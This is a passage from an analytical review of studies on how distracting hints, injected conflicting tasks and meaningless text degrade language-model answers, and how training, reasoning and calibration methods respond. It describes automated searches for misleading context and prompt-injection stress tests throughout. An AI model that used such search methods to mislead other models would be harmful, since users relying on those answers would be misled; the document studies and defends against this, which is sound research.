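Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to an answer, and $\pi_0$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets the scale. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The formula contains no term for distractions, so what the model learns depends on how the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones.

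Huang and colleagues assembled about 1,200 pairs from answers that models had given in their earlier experiments. They kept about 240 pairs for testing and never split versions of the same original question between training and test, so the trained models could not succeed by memorising answers. The table shows accuracy on the test questions, with three untrained models for comparison.

| Model | Before training | After training |
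|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 25.7% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 44.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 19.5% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 56.8% | not trained |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.9% | not trained |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.2% | not trained |

With 240 questions, each figure is uncertain by about three points, so these gains are too large to be due to chance. Phi-3.5-mini even overtook GPT-4o, a far larger model, although GPT-4o had not been trained on questions of this kind.

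The test set was probably somewhat easier than the full collection of distractions. GPT-4o scored 57% on it, compared with an average of about 42% on the four altered datasets in the largest experiment. One likely reason is that every pair needed a correct answer from some model's responses, which would exclude questions that every model got wrong, including many of the unfair ones.

### Ability or knowledge?

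Huang and colleagues conclude that distracted models know the answers but lack the ability to keep their attention on the question. Part of their evidence is that the models answer the original questions correctly, though a model can do that without being sure of the answer. They also argue that the problem must lie deep in the model's decision-making, because training helped and an instruction to ignore distractions did not. But the instruction would also have failed if the models could not tell which sentences to ignore.

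Their most direct evidence is the share of originally incorrect answers that stayed incorrect after training, which they label "Retain". It was 78.8% for Gemma-2-2B, 76.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 82.1% for Phi-3.5-mini. They reason that models that still get most of these questions wrong have not gained much knowledge.

The figures in the column presumably describe the unaltered questions, which would mean that training corrected between 18% and 24% of the errors on those. They cannot describe the questions with distractions, because Phi-3.5-mini got 80.5% of those wrong before training and only 32% afterward. If 82.1% of the errors had remained, it would still have failed on 66% of the questions.

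On that reading, the evidence is good for Phi-3.5-mini. Even if it had known none of the answers beforehand, newly learned answers could account for only about 18 points of its 48.5-point gain. For the other two models, the same calculation gives at most 21 and 24 points, slightly more than their gains of 17.5 and 22.8. Both models surely knew many of the answers already, so new knowledge would have contributed less than that, but the "Retain" column does not show how much less. The column also leaves out questions that a model used to answer correctly, so it cannot show whether training made the model forget some of those answers and lowered its ordinary accuracy.

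Besides ability and knowledge, learned shortcuts could explain the improvement after training. The writer model composed every added sentence to favour a wrong option, so a model could learn to avoid whichever option the surrounding text supports. This habit would raise its test score without improving its judgement of relevance, and would make it less accurate when a document supports the right answer. A model could also learn what correct options tend to look like. Huang and colleagues print three examples of answers that training corrected, and in all three the correct option is a denial: no place has constant rain, coffee does not affect growth, and no rules bind all artificial intelligences. A model that had learned only to prefer the sceptical option would get all three right, though three examples prove little. A test with added sentences that support the *correct* option would distinguish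 these habits from real judgement.

The explanations the models gave after training are mixed evidence. In the question about rain, Gemma-2-2B had first chosen England. After training, it dismissed the correct option as "a general statement and not an option", then chose it anyway. Phi-3.5-mini's new answer about coffee was better reasoned. It noted that the added text was about excessive caffeine and that moderate amounts are unlikely to matter much. The model read the added sentence more carefully rather than ignoring it, which took some knowledge of caffeine. Recognising a misleading hint often takes knowledge of the subject, so ability and knowledge are hard to separate.

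### Resisting injected tasks

Zhang and colleagues trained four reasoning models to resist prompts that contain an extra task and a conflicting command. They took ordinary prompts from a public training dataset and inserted the same five kinds of tasks they used in their tests. Three strong models answered the altered prompts, and one of them, gpt-oss-120b, also judged which answers were correct and undistracted. The researchers discarded items that every model had handled well. After further checks, they had about 5,100 good answers for *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, and 1,500 pairs for DPO.

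The table gives accuracy on MMLU-Redux. The first four columns of figures are averages over prompts with an injected mathematics, programming or logic task. The last column shows accuracy without an injected task, before and after the full training.

| Model | Untrained | DPO only | Supervised only | Supervised, then DPO | Nothing injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 30.2% | 30.0% | 38.5% | 39.0% | 63.2% → 65.3% |
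| Qwen-3-4B | 13.7% | 14.4% | 60.7% | 60.6% | 80.3% → 79.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 4.5% | 4.9% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 84.0% → 82.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 7.2% | 7.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 74.9% → 75.5% |

In their conclusion, Zhang and colleagues mistakenly describe Qwen-3-8B's rise in MMLU-Redux accuracy from 4.9% to 57.8% as a rise in its AIME score. AIME supplied only some of the injected tasks. The 4.9% is also from the model trained with DPO alone, though the untrained model scored almost the same, at 4.5%.

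Nearly all of the improvement came from supervised training. DPO alone changed accuracy by less than one point, whereas in the tree-search experiment it raised accuracy by 17 to 49 points. It is unclear why the results differ, because the experiments used different models, data and settings, but DPO's success on tree-search distractions evidently does not extend to every kind of added text.

The gains also varied by task. When the models had to judge which of two responses was better, the full training raised Qwen-3-8B's accuracy under attack from about 6% to 57%, but DeepSeek-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from about 5% to 3%. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, most gains were below ten points. DeepSeek-Llama-8B gained about two points on this test, with an average score of 18.9% across the three kinds of injected task. The main results list its score as 56.6%, a gain of 39.9 points,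 because the three scores were mistakenly added together instead of averaged.

All four models became slightly less accurate on ordinary tasks, losing between one and four points on a test of tool use with nothing injected. Phi-4-reasoning-mini also became far more expensive to run, because its average response to an unaltered MMLU-Redux question grew from 2,183 tokens to 10,819.

### Rewarding the right source

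Lee and colleagues built a training set called NoisyInstruct, in which a question may come with a distraction, a helpful hint, both or neither. They used it to compare supervised training with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes those with high rewards more likely. One version of reinforcement learning rewarded only a correct final answer. The other also required the model to copy or paraphrase the information it found helpful into a marked part of its reasoning, and gave an extra reward, called Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE), if this matched the known helpful source.

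These are the harmonic means on the eleven NoisyBench datasets when the added texts matched the question:

| Model | Untrained | Supervised | Reward for the answer | Reward for answer and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Rewarding both the answer and the source raised the average in all nine combinations of model and noise, but the largest model gained only 2% to 7%. The 306% gain reported for the DeepSeek model is again partly due to the harmonic mean, since its ordinary average rose 58%, from 26.8 to 42.4. The 55% gain reported for Qwen3-4B with random documents appears to be a mistake. The researchers report that its harmonic mean rose from 35.7 to 55.5, but the eleven scores they list have a harmonic mean of about 45, which would make the gain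 25%.

Supervised training lowered the average in eight of the nine cases, which the researchers attribute to *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier skills during new training. The comparison covers only noisy inputs, so it cannot show whether the models lost general skill or resistance to noise. The researchers state that training with the extra reward also improves performance on clean inputs.

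Supervised training probably worked better for Zhang and colleagues because their models could resist an injected task by learning one rule, to do the main task and ignore the other command. The tasks in NoisyBench are too varied for a single rule to separate useful text from useless text. The extra reward addresses this problem more directly, but it requires training questions for which the researchers already know which information is helpful.

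Zhang and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning can make models *more* distractible, but their text and table contradict each other. They compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, one of which had additional reinforcement training on problems with checkable answers. According to the text, this training improved accuracy without distractions and reduced it with them. In the table as labelled, the version with the additional training scored slightly lower without distractions and higher with every kind of distraction, for instance 9.7% against 0.7% on general-knowledge questions with injected arithmetic. Either the column labels or the conclusion must be reversed, so the comparison is not evidence for either view.

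### New distractions after training

A model trained to ignore distractions may resist only the kinds in its training data, as Jia and Liang's retrained model apparently did in 2017. The best check is to run the search again against the trained model.

Huang and colleagues tested their trained models on new questions, but the distractions came from the same earlier search, which had selected them for their effect on other models. They did not search for new weaknesses in the trained models. Zhang and colleagues used the same kinds of injected task in training and testing. They also drew the mathematics tasks from an exam with only 30 problems, so some problems may have appeared in both. Lee and colleagues took the random documents and chats in their training data from different collections than those in the benchmark. However, they used the same procedure to generate the matching texts for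 both, and they did not search for new weaknesses either.

Yang and colleagues trained models on GSM-DC problems and found that including strong distractions in the training data improved performance, both on problems like those in training and on problems outside that range. Because the same program generates the problems and their distractions, this study also tested models on the kind of text they were trained on.

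They improved the results further with a tree search over possible next steps in the model's solution. A second model, called a process reward model, scores each step so that the program can continue the most promising partial solutions. This search keeps the problem and its distractions fixed and helps the model answer correctly, whereas Huang and colleagues use tree search to find distractions that make the model fail. The search over solution steps leaves the model unchanged but adds computation to every answer.

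Hou and colleagues appear to be the only ones who searched again after training. They used MASTER to rewrite problems from the training part of GSM8K, had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solve the new versions, and kept 3,678 correct solutions. They then trained Llama-3-8B on this material and evaluated the trained models with MASTER:

| Training | Questions broken by the search |
|---|---|
| None | 64.0% |
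| DPO | 59.7% |
| Supervised | 50.7% |

If each figure comes from 300 questions, as in the main experiment, the 13-point reduction after supervised training is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 4-point reduction after DPO could be. Even the better of the two trained models failed on half of the questions it could solve in their original form.

These failure rates include only questions that the model solves in their original form, so they don't show whether training changed its ordinary accuracy. Before training, Llama-3-8B solved 76.4% of the original GSM8K problems, and it still solved 27.5% of all the problems after the search for distracting contexts. With a failure rate of 50.7%, the trained model would solve more than 27.5% after the search unless its accuracy on the original problems had fallen below about 56%.

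The improvement may also come mostly from better arithmetic rather than from learning to ignore distractions. The training solutions came from a much stronger model and could have made Llama-3-8B better at arithmetic in general, and models that solve more of the original problems tend to withstand MASTER better. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to train another copy of Llama-3-8B on the stronger model's solutions to the unaltered problems and run the search against it too.

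## What do fixed test sets and average scores miss?

One fixed test set is enough if all models fail on the same distracting text. But if their weaknesses differ, a test set built from text that distracts one model may make another look more robust than it is.

### Distractions that carry over to other models

In their largest experiment, Huang and colleagues searched for distractions against GPT-4o-mini alone and then gave the altered questions to six other models. The table shows how many percentage points lower each model's accuracy was on the altered questions than on the originals.

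| Model | CommonsenseQA | OpenbookQA | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (target of the search) | 63.7 | 66.8 | 53.2 | 44.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 60.7 | 63.6 | 41.3 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.6 | 59.2 | 39.5 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4 | 59.5 | 39.7 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.3 | 57.5 | 31.8 | 26.3 |
| o1-mini | 56.0 | 51.9 | 35.2 | 22.6 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 52.9 | 42.4 | 23.2 | 10.6 |

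Selection effects probably inflate all of these losses, but the distractions harmed every model on every dataset, and they harmed the target, GPT-4o-mini, most. The other six models lost an average of 57 points on CommonsenseQA, about 89% of the target's loss, but only 26 points on TruthfulQA, or 58% of the target's loss there.

In the table, all seven models lost less on MMLU, which has the most specialised questions, than on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. This doesn't fit Huang and colleagues' suggestion that questions about a field of knowledge reveal models' weaknesses more than questions about trustworthiness do. Unfair questions may be part of the reason, since student reviewers found that CommonsenseQA had the largest share of questions whose answer had changed. If the added text really does favour another option, every competent model should switch to it. But the reviewers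 found a changed answer in only 9% of cases, too few to explain a gap of 30 points.

Distractions found using weaker models also worked on stronger ones, as in CatAttack. GPT-4o and Claude-3.5-Sonnet both scored below 50% on distractions from a search against Gemma-2-27B. GPT-4o-mini did nearly as badly on distractions found against GPT-4o (23.5%) as on those found against itself (18.5%).

Any two models also agree about 82% of the time on whether a search can break a question, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. If 56% of questions are breakable for each model and the two sets are unrelated, the models will agree on

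$$0.56^2 + 0.44^2 \approx 51\%$$

of them. An agreement of 82% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.63. Put another way, a question that breaks one model has an 84% chance of breaking the other, while a question that one model withstands has only a 20% chance.

In the standard set-up, each model wrote its own distractions, so this agreement reflects the questions rather than any particular distracting text. Part of it may come from questions that both models get wrong even without a distraction, which the algorithm as printed counts as broken.

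### Changes in both directions

A search for distractions looks only for failures. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured improvements as well, using text that could not hint at any answer. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who inserted extra tasks into prompts.)

They made up 10,000 pseudo-words, random strings of three to eight letters such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", and removed any that resembled common English words. They combined these into ten contexts of 10,000 tokens (around 21,000 characters) each. Each context went before the question as a separate message. They used 190 questions from GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and 500 each from MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions).

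Every model answered each question 20 times without added text and twice with each of the ten contexts, so both conditions had 20 answers. The models ran at temperature 1, with reasoning switched off or set as low as the model allowed. Another language model graded the answers.

Let $r_{i0}$ be the success rate on question $i$ with nothing added and $r_{ij}$ the success rate with context $j$. With $M$ contexts, the change on that question is

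$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_{ij} - r_{i0}$$

The average of $\Delta_i$ over all $N$ questions is the ordinary change in accuracy. *Instability* averages the size of the change and ignores its direction:

$$\text{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

If accuracy on one question falls from 90% to 50% and accuracy on another rises from 30% to 70%, the average stays at 60%, but the instability is 40 points because each question's accuracy changed by that much.

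*Worst-tail degradation* is the average loss on the questions that suffered most. If $\Delta_{(1)} \le \Delta_{(2)} \le \dots$ are the changes in order, starting with the largest loss, and $m$ is the number of questions in the worst $K$ percent, then

$$\text{WTD}_K = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \Delta_{(\ell)}$$

The researchers set $K$ to 10, so for 500 questions this is the average loss on the worst 50.

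Both measures still average over the ten contexts first, so if one string of pseudo-words helps the model answer a question and another harms it, the two effects cancel within $\Delta_i$. Neither measure gives worst-case accuracy, which would require scoring each question under its most harmful context.

### The noise floor

Random variation alone makes both instability and worst-tail degradation positive. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, its accuracy on two sets of 20 answers to the same prompt will differ by about 12.5 percentage points on average. Instability counts every such difference as a change, and worst-tail degradation is calculated from the largest chance drops.

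Zhang and colleagues estimated this *noise floor* from the answers without added text. For each question, a program drew 20 of those answers at random, with repeats allowed, as a pretend baseline. It then drew ten pairs from the same answers as pretend contexts and calculated both measures. No context was involved, so any value above zero was noise. They averaged the results of 1,000 trials and subtracted that average from the measured values.

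Correcting for noise roughly halved the measured instability and worst-tail degradation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro. Noise accounted for 2.2 of the 4.6 points of instability and 10.6 of the 20.6 points of worst-tail degradation.

As a check, the researchers also chose the worst tenth of the questions using half of the answers and measured the loss on the other half. The headline MASTER results lacked this kind of fresh measurement. GPT-5.5 lost 12.0 points on this check, compared with 10.0 after subtracting the noise floor, and the check gave a higher loss than the subtraction in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset. Subtracting the noise floor therefore probably removes slightly too much, because noise adds less to a large real change than it produces when there is no real change.

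### Stable averages, unstable answers

These are the results on MMLU-Pro in percentage points, after the correction for noise:

| Model | Accuracy with nothing added | Change in accuracy | Instability | Average loss on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
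| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok-4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1 shows the problem most clearly. Its overall accuracy did not change, although its worst 50 questions lost almost 20 points each, so gains on other questions must have offset those losses. GPT-5.5 was the most stable of the models tested without reasoning. Its average changed by no more than 0.9 points on any of the four datasets, but the loss on its worst tenth of questions ranged from 4.3 to 12.2 points.

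The hidden harm is small for GPT-5.5, because a loss of 10 points on a tenth of the questions lowers overall accuracy by only one point. It is larger for Mistral-Large-3, which lost about half of its success rate points on the worst tenth of questions in each of three datasets (47.3, 51.6 and 53.2).

A before-and-after comparison of average accuracy would have revealed some of the effects. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points of accuracy on SimpleQA with an instability of 6.9, so nearly all of its changes were from correct to incorrect. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA.

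Some of the individual changes are simple. One question asks for 22 / 2 + 9, with ten options. With nothing added, GPT-5.4 began its reply with the option 19, then worked out that the sum was 20 and switched to the right option. With the pseudo-words in front, it also began with 19, but it miscalculated 11 + 9 as 19 and kept that answer. Another question asks for the lowest price at which a manufacturer avoids a short-term loss on a saw with $13 of direct costs and $10 of overhead. The correct answer is $13, because overhead doesn't count in the short term. GPT-5.4 first added the two costs and answered $23. It answered $13 when the pseudo-words came first, even though they contained no information about how to treat overhead.

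Longer distractions generally hurt performance more, but even ten tokens of pseudo-words had a noticeable effect. GPT-5.4's loss on its worst tenth kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. Length also changed which questions were affected. For GPT-5.4, the changes at 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those at 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those at 10,000. A test with short distractions may therefore poorly predict how the same model performs after a long document.

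Reasoning helped a great deal. A low reasoning setting was enough to bring GPT-5.4 close to GPT-5.5 on both measures, and it raised accuracy on the original questions from 81.2% to 87.9%. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and the loss on its worst tenth from 19.7 to 6.4 points. The main results therefore overstate the risk for people who use these models with reasoning on. But raising the setting from medium to high did not reduce the worst-tail loss of either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At the high setting, most of GPT-5.4's calculation errors were gone, and its remaining failures came largely from solving a different problem or applying the wrong rule.

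Training can make a model more accurate but less stable. Google's Gemma-4-12B scored 58.5% on MMLU before the final stages of training that turn a model into an assistant and 78.5% after them. Over the same stages, the loss on its worst tenth rose from 24.5 to 40.7 points. A developer who tracked only the average score would have seen the improvement and missed the larger loss.

### Each model has its own bad questions

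Whether the pseudo-words made a question easier or harder for one model barely helped predict their effect on the same question for another. Across pairs of models, the mean correlation between these effects was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA.

Noise can hide a real correlation, so Zhang and colleagues split the answers in half and checked how well each model's changes in one half agreed with its changes in the other. On MMLU-Pro, the agreement was good enough that a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have appeared as at least 0.22, so noise does not explain the lack of a shared pattern. Even two versions of the same model can have nearly uncorrelated changes. For Gemma-4-12B, the correlation between the changes before and after its final training was 0.01.

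The most harmed questions overlapped slightly more between models than chance predicts. By the reported figures, two models shared about 8 of their 50 most harmed questions on MMLU-Pro, whereas unrelated lists would share 5. One possible explanation is that most models' answers to some questions change easily, and chance determines whether each model does better or worse on them.

When context was added, a model's answers tended to change more on questions it had answered inconsistently without it, though not in any particular direction. The correlation between this uncertainty and the size of the change was 0.66 when the researchers calculated both from the same answers, but 0.21 when they used separate answers for each, so most of the first figure was shared noise. Three language models also flagged questions that were ambiguous or lacked necessary information, but these flags were unrelated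 to the changes.

For a single model, the kind of text mattered less. The researchers repeated the test on GPT-5.4 with random tokens, random web pages, and a chat history in which the model answers other questions from the same dataset, and all three caused instability. The changes under different kinds of text had a mean correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA, so questions affected by one kind were somewhat more likely to be affected by another.

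### One weakness or two?

Hints towards a wrong option harmed every model they met, while meaningless text harmed each model in different places. The two results are compatible if the texts act differently. Let $m$ be the lead that a model gives the correct answer over its closest rival. Adding text changes the lead to

$$m' = m - h + e$$

where $h$ is the pull of a hint towards the rival and $e$ is a disturbance that depends on the model and has no preferred direction. The model answers wrongly when $m'$ falls below zero. Pseudo-words have no meaning, so $h$ is zero and only the disturbance remains, which is unrelated from one model to the next. A hint means much the same thing to every model that can read it, so it lowers the lead in all of them at once.

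This is consistent with Jia and Liang's 2017 test, in which gibberish chosen to mislead one model was far less effective against a model of another type, while readable decoy sentences transferred better.

On this account, both kinds of text exploit a small lead. The results on reasoning suggest that susceptibility to hints is nevertheless a separate fault, though it probably does the most damage where the lead is already small. Answering step by step removed over two thirds of GPT-4.1's instability on MMLU-Pro. But Huang and colleagues also had their models think step by step, and the hints still worked. Even o1-mini, which OpenAI built to reason at length, lost 41 points on average, close to the average of 43 for all six models outside the search. A model can use extra steps to catch a slip in arithmetic, but it can also use them to build an argument on the hint, as in the answer about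 car engines and minerals.

The evidence for this is indirect. Huang and colleagues tested models from 2024, and Zhang and colleagues tested much newer ones on mostly different questions. Their main figures also aren't directly comparable, because the correlation of 0.00 is based on gains and losses under ten random texts, while the 82% agreement is based only on whether a long search ended in failure. A direct test would run the same models on the same questions with a hint, with a neutral sentence of equal length and with pseudo-words, then compare the changes on each question.

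### What a fixed set leaves out

Gains and losses cancel out because the scores are averaged, not because the test set is fixed. Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same ten contexts and found the hidden changes by repeating the questions and reporting each one separately. Accuracy can drop only slightly even when many answers change. Without results for individual questions, the claim by Wang and colleagues that fixed distractions have little effect on current models can't be treated as a sign of robustness.

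Asking a model each of 1,690 questions forty times produces 67,600 answers, and the researchers name this amount of work as an obstacle to wider use.

Faults specific to one model are a harder problem for test builders who select items by difficulty. Suppose a team keeps the 50 MMLU-Pro questions on which pseudo-words harmed GPT-5.4 most. At the average overlap, only about 8 of these would be among another model's worst 50. The test would make GPT-5.4 look unusually fragile and miss most of the other model's worst questions. Selecting hints this way is less risky because hints transfer between models, but it is still risky. On TruthfulQA, Claude-3.5-Sonnet lost only 10.6 points on distractions chosen for GPT-4o-mini, and nobody can tell from that figure how much it would have lost on distractions chosen for Claude.

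Published test items can also end up in the training data of later models. A model might then learn the answers, or learn to ignore sentences of a familiar form, as Jia and Liang's retrained model apparently did. Outsiders can rarely check, because companies seldom publish their training data. Automated search only partly prevents this. It generates new distractions, but Huang and colleagues added theirs to questions from old public datasets. A model may resist a distraction only because it has memorised the original answer.

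People who build a fixed test set also have to guess what will distract a model, and few would have guessed that ten tokens of random letters could change an answer. The tree search would not have found this either, because its writer model writes only hints. A search explores many sentences, but only of the kind its designers had in mind.

### What a search gives up

When a search adapts to each model, the models are tested on different contexts. The searches by Huang and colleagues made GPT-4o fail on 52.7% of questions, Qwen2.5-72B on 56.3%, Llama-3.1-70B on 58.1% and Gemma-2-27B on 59.2%. These figures don't reliably rank the models' robustness, because each model also wrote the hints used against it. GPT-4o's lower figure could mean that it resists hints better or that its hints were weaker. Luck and the number of tries also affect the figures.

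Such a result is also hard to repeat. The writer model generates its sentences at a temperature of 0.7, so a second run produces different text. If a company withdraws or changes the writer model, nobody can run the same search again. A later team that gets a better score for a new model can't be sure whether the model improved or the search got worse.

The usual compromise is to search for distracting text against one model and then test other models on the same text, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini. The six other models' scores can be compared because they all face identical questions. GPT-4o-mini's own score is not comparable with theirs, because the search chose text that made it fail. It would be fairer to search against several models and score each one only on text found using the others. Either way, the resulting collection is a new fixed test set with the usual limits,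 and it is better at exposing weaknesses that models share than those specific to one model.

To find the hints that work best on a particular model, a tester has to choose the text for that model, which makes the test unsuitable for comparing models. Random contexts avoid this problem because they are the same for every model. They still reveal each model's own bad questions, but only those that random text can trigger.

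### Correcting a model's confidence

Some uses of distraction don't require models to be comparable. *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) compares each model only with itself and uses how the model reacts to distractions to estimate how far to trust a given answer.

A model should be *well calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Language models are often overconfident. *Expected calibration error* measures miscalibration by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size.

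CaliDist first records the model's answer $\hat{y}$ and its confidence $p$. It then repeats the question with one or more distractions for each option the model did not choose. Some are assertions of a wrong answer ("Wikipedia claims the answer is ..."), some are questions about one ("Do you think the answer could be ...?"), and some are false cues inserted into the material itself. These distractions are more direct than the hints in the tree search because most of them name the wrong answer.

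Let $y_j$ be the answer under distraction $j$ and $p_j$ its confidence. With $k$ distractions, the program calculates

$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}[y_j \ne \hat{y}]\,p_j, \qquad \delta = \left|\,p - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j\right|$$

The first quantity is high when the model often changes its answer and is confident in the new one. The second is high when its confidence shifts. The program combines them into a reliability score and uses that to shrink the original confidence:

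$$\lambda = \frac{1-\mu}{\delta + \epsilon}, \qquad p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p}{1+e^{-\beta(\lambda-\alpha)}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The program rescales $\lambda$ to the range 0 to 10 before the last step and picks $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each task using 200 questions with known answers.

Jawad and Caragea give an example that skips the rescaling and sets $\alpha$ to 2 and $\beta$ to 1. A model is 90% confident and mostly keeps its answer under distraction ($\mu = 0.1$), but its average confidence falls to 40%. Then $\delta$ is 0.5, $\lambda$ is 1.8, and the corrected confidence is about 41%. The method doesn't change the model's answer, so it has no effect on accuracy.

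The method works well on confidence taken from the probabilities a model assigns to its words. Over three datasets, it reduced average calibration error from 20.6% to between 2.8% and 4.1% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 17.5% to between 4.3% and 5.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, depending on the style of distraction.

Part of such a gain could come from lowering all of an overconfident model's confidence scores, which requires no distractions. A better test is whether the corrected scores separate right answers from wrong ones, since multiplying every score by the same constant can't improve that. Jawad and Caragea tested this with Qwen3-8B on four datasets, measuring how often a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one (50% is chance). The rate rose on all four, for example from 70.0% to 77.6% on CommonsenseQA, so the model's reaction to distraction does carry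 information about whether its answer is right.

The correction works much less well when the model states its confidence in words, which is all that some commercial systems allow. Depending on which of three styles was used, GPT-4o-mini's average error went from 11.9% to between 10.9% and 12.2%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's went from 12.7% to between 12.3% and 13.0%. Two of the three styles slightly increased each model's error, although the paper describes notable improvements.

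The formula may be part of the problem. Models often state the same round number every time, which makes $\delta$ zero and $\lambda$ enormous. After rescaling, those answers would score near 10 and nearly all others near 0, so the method could not distinguish a slightly shaken answer from a badly shaken one.
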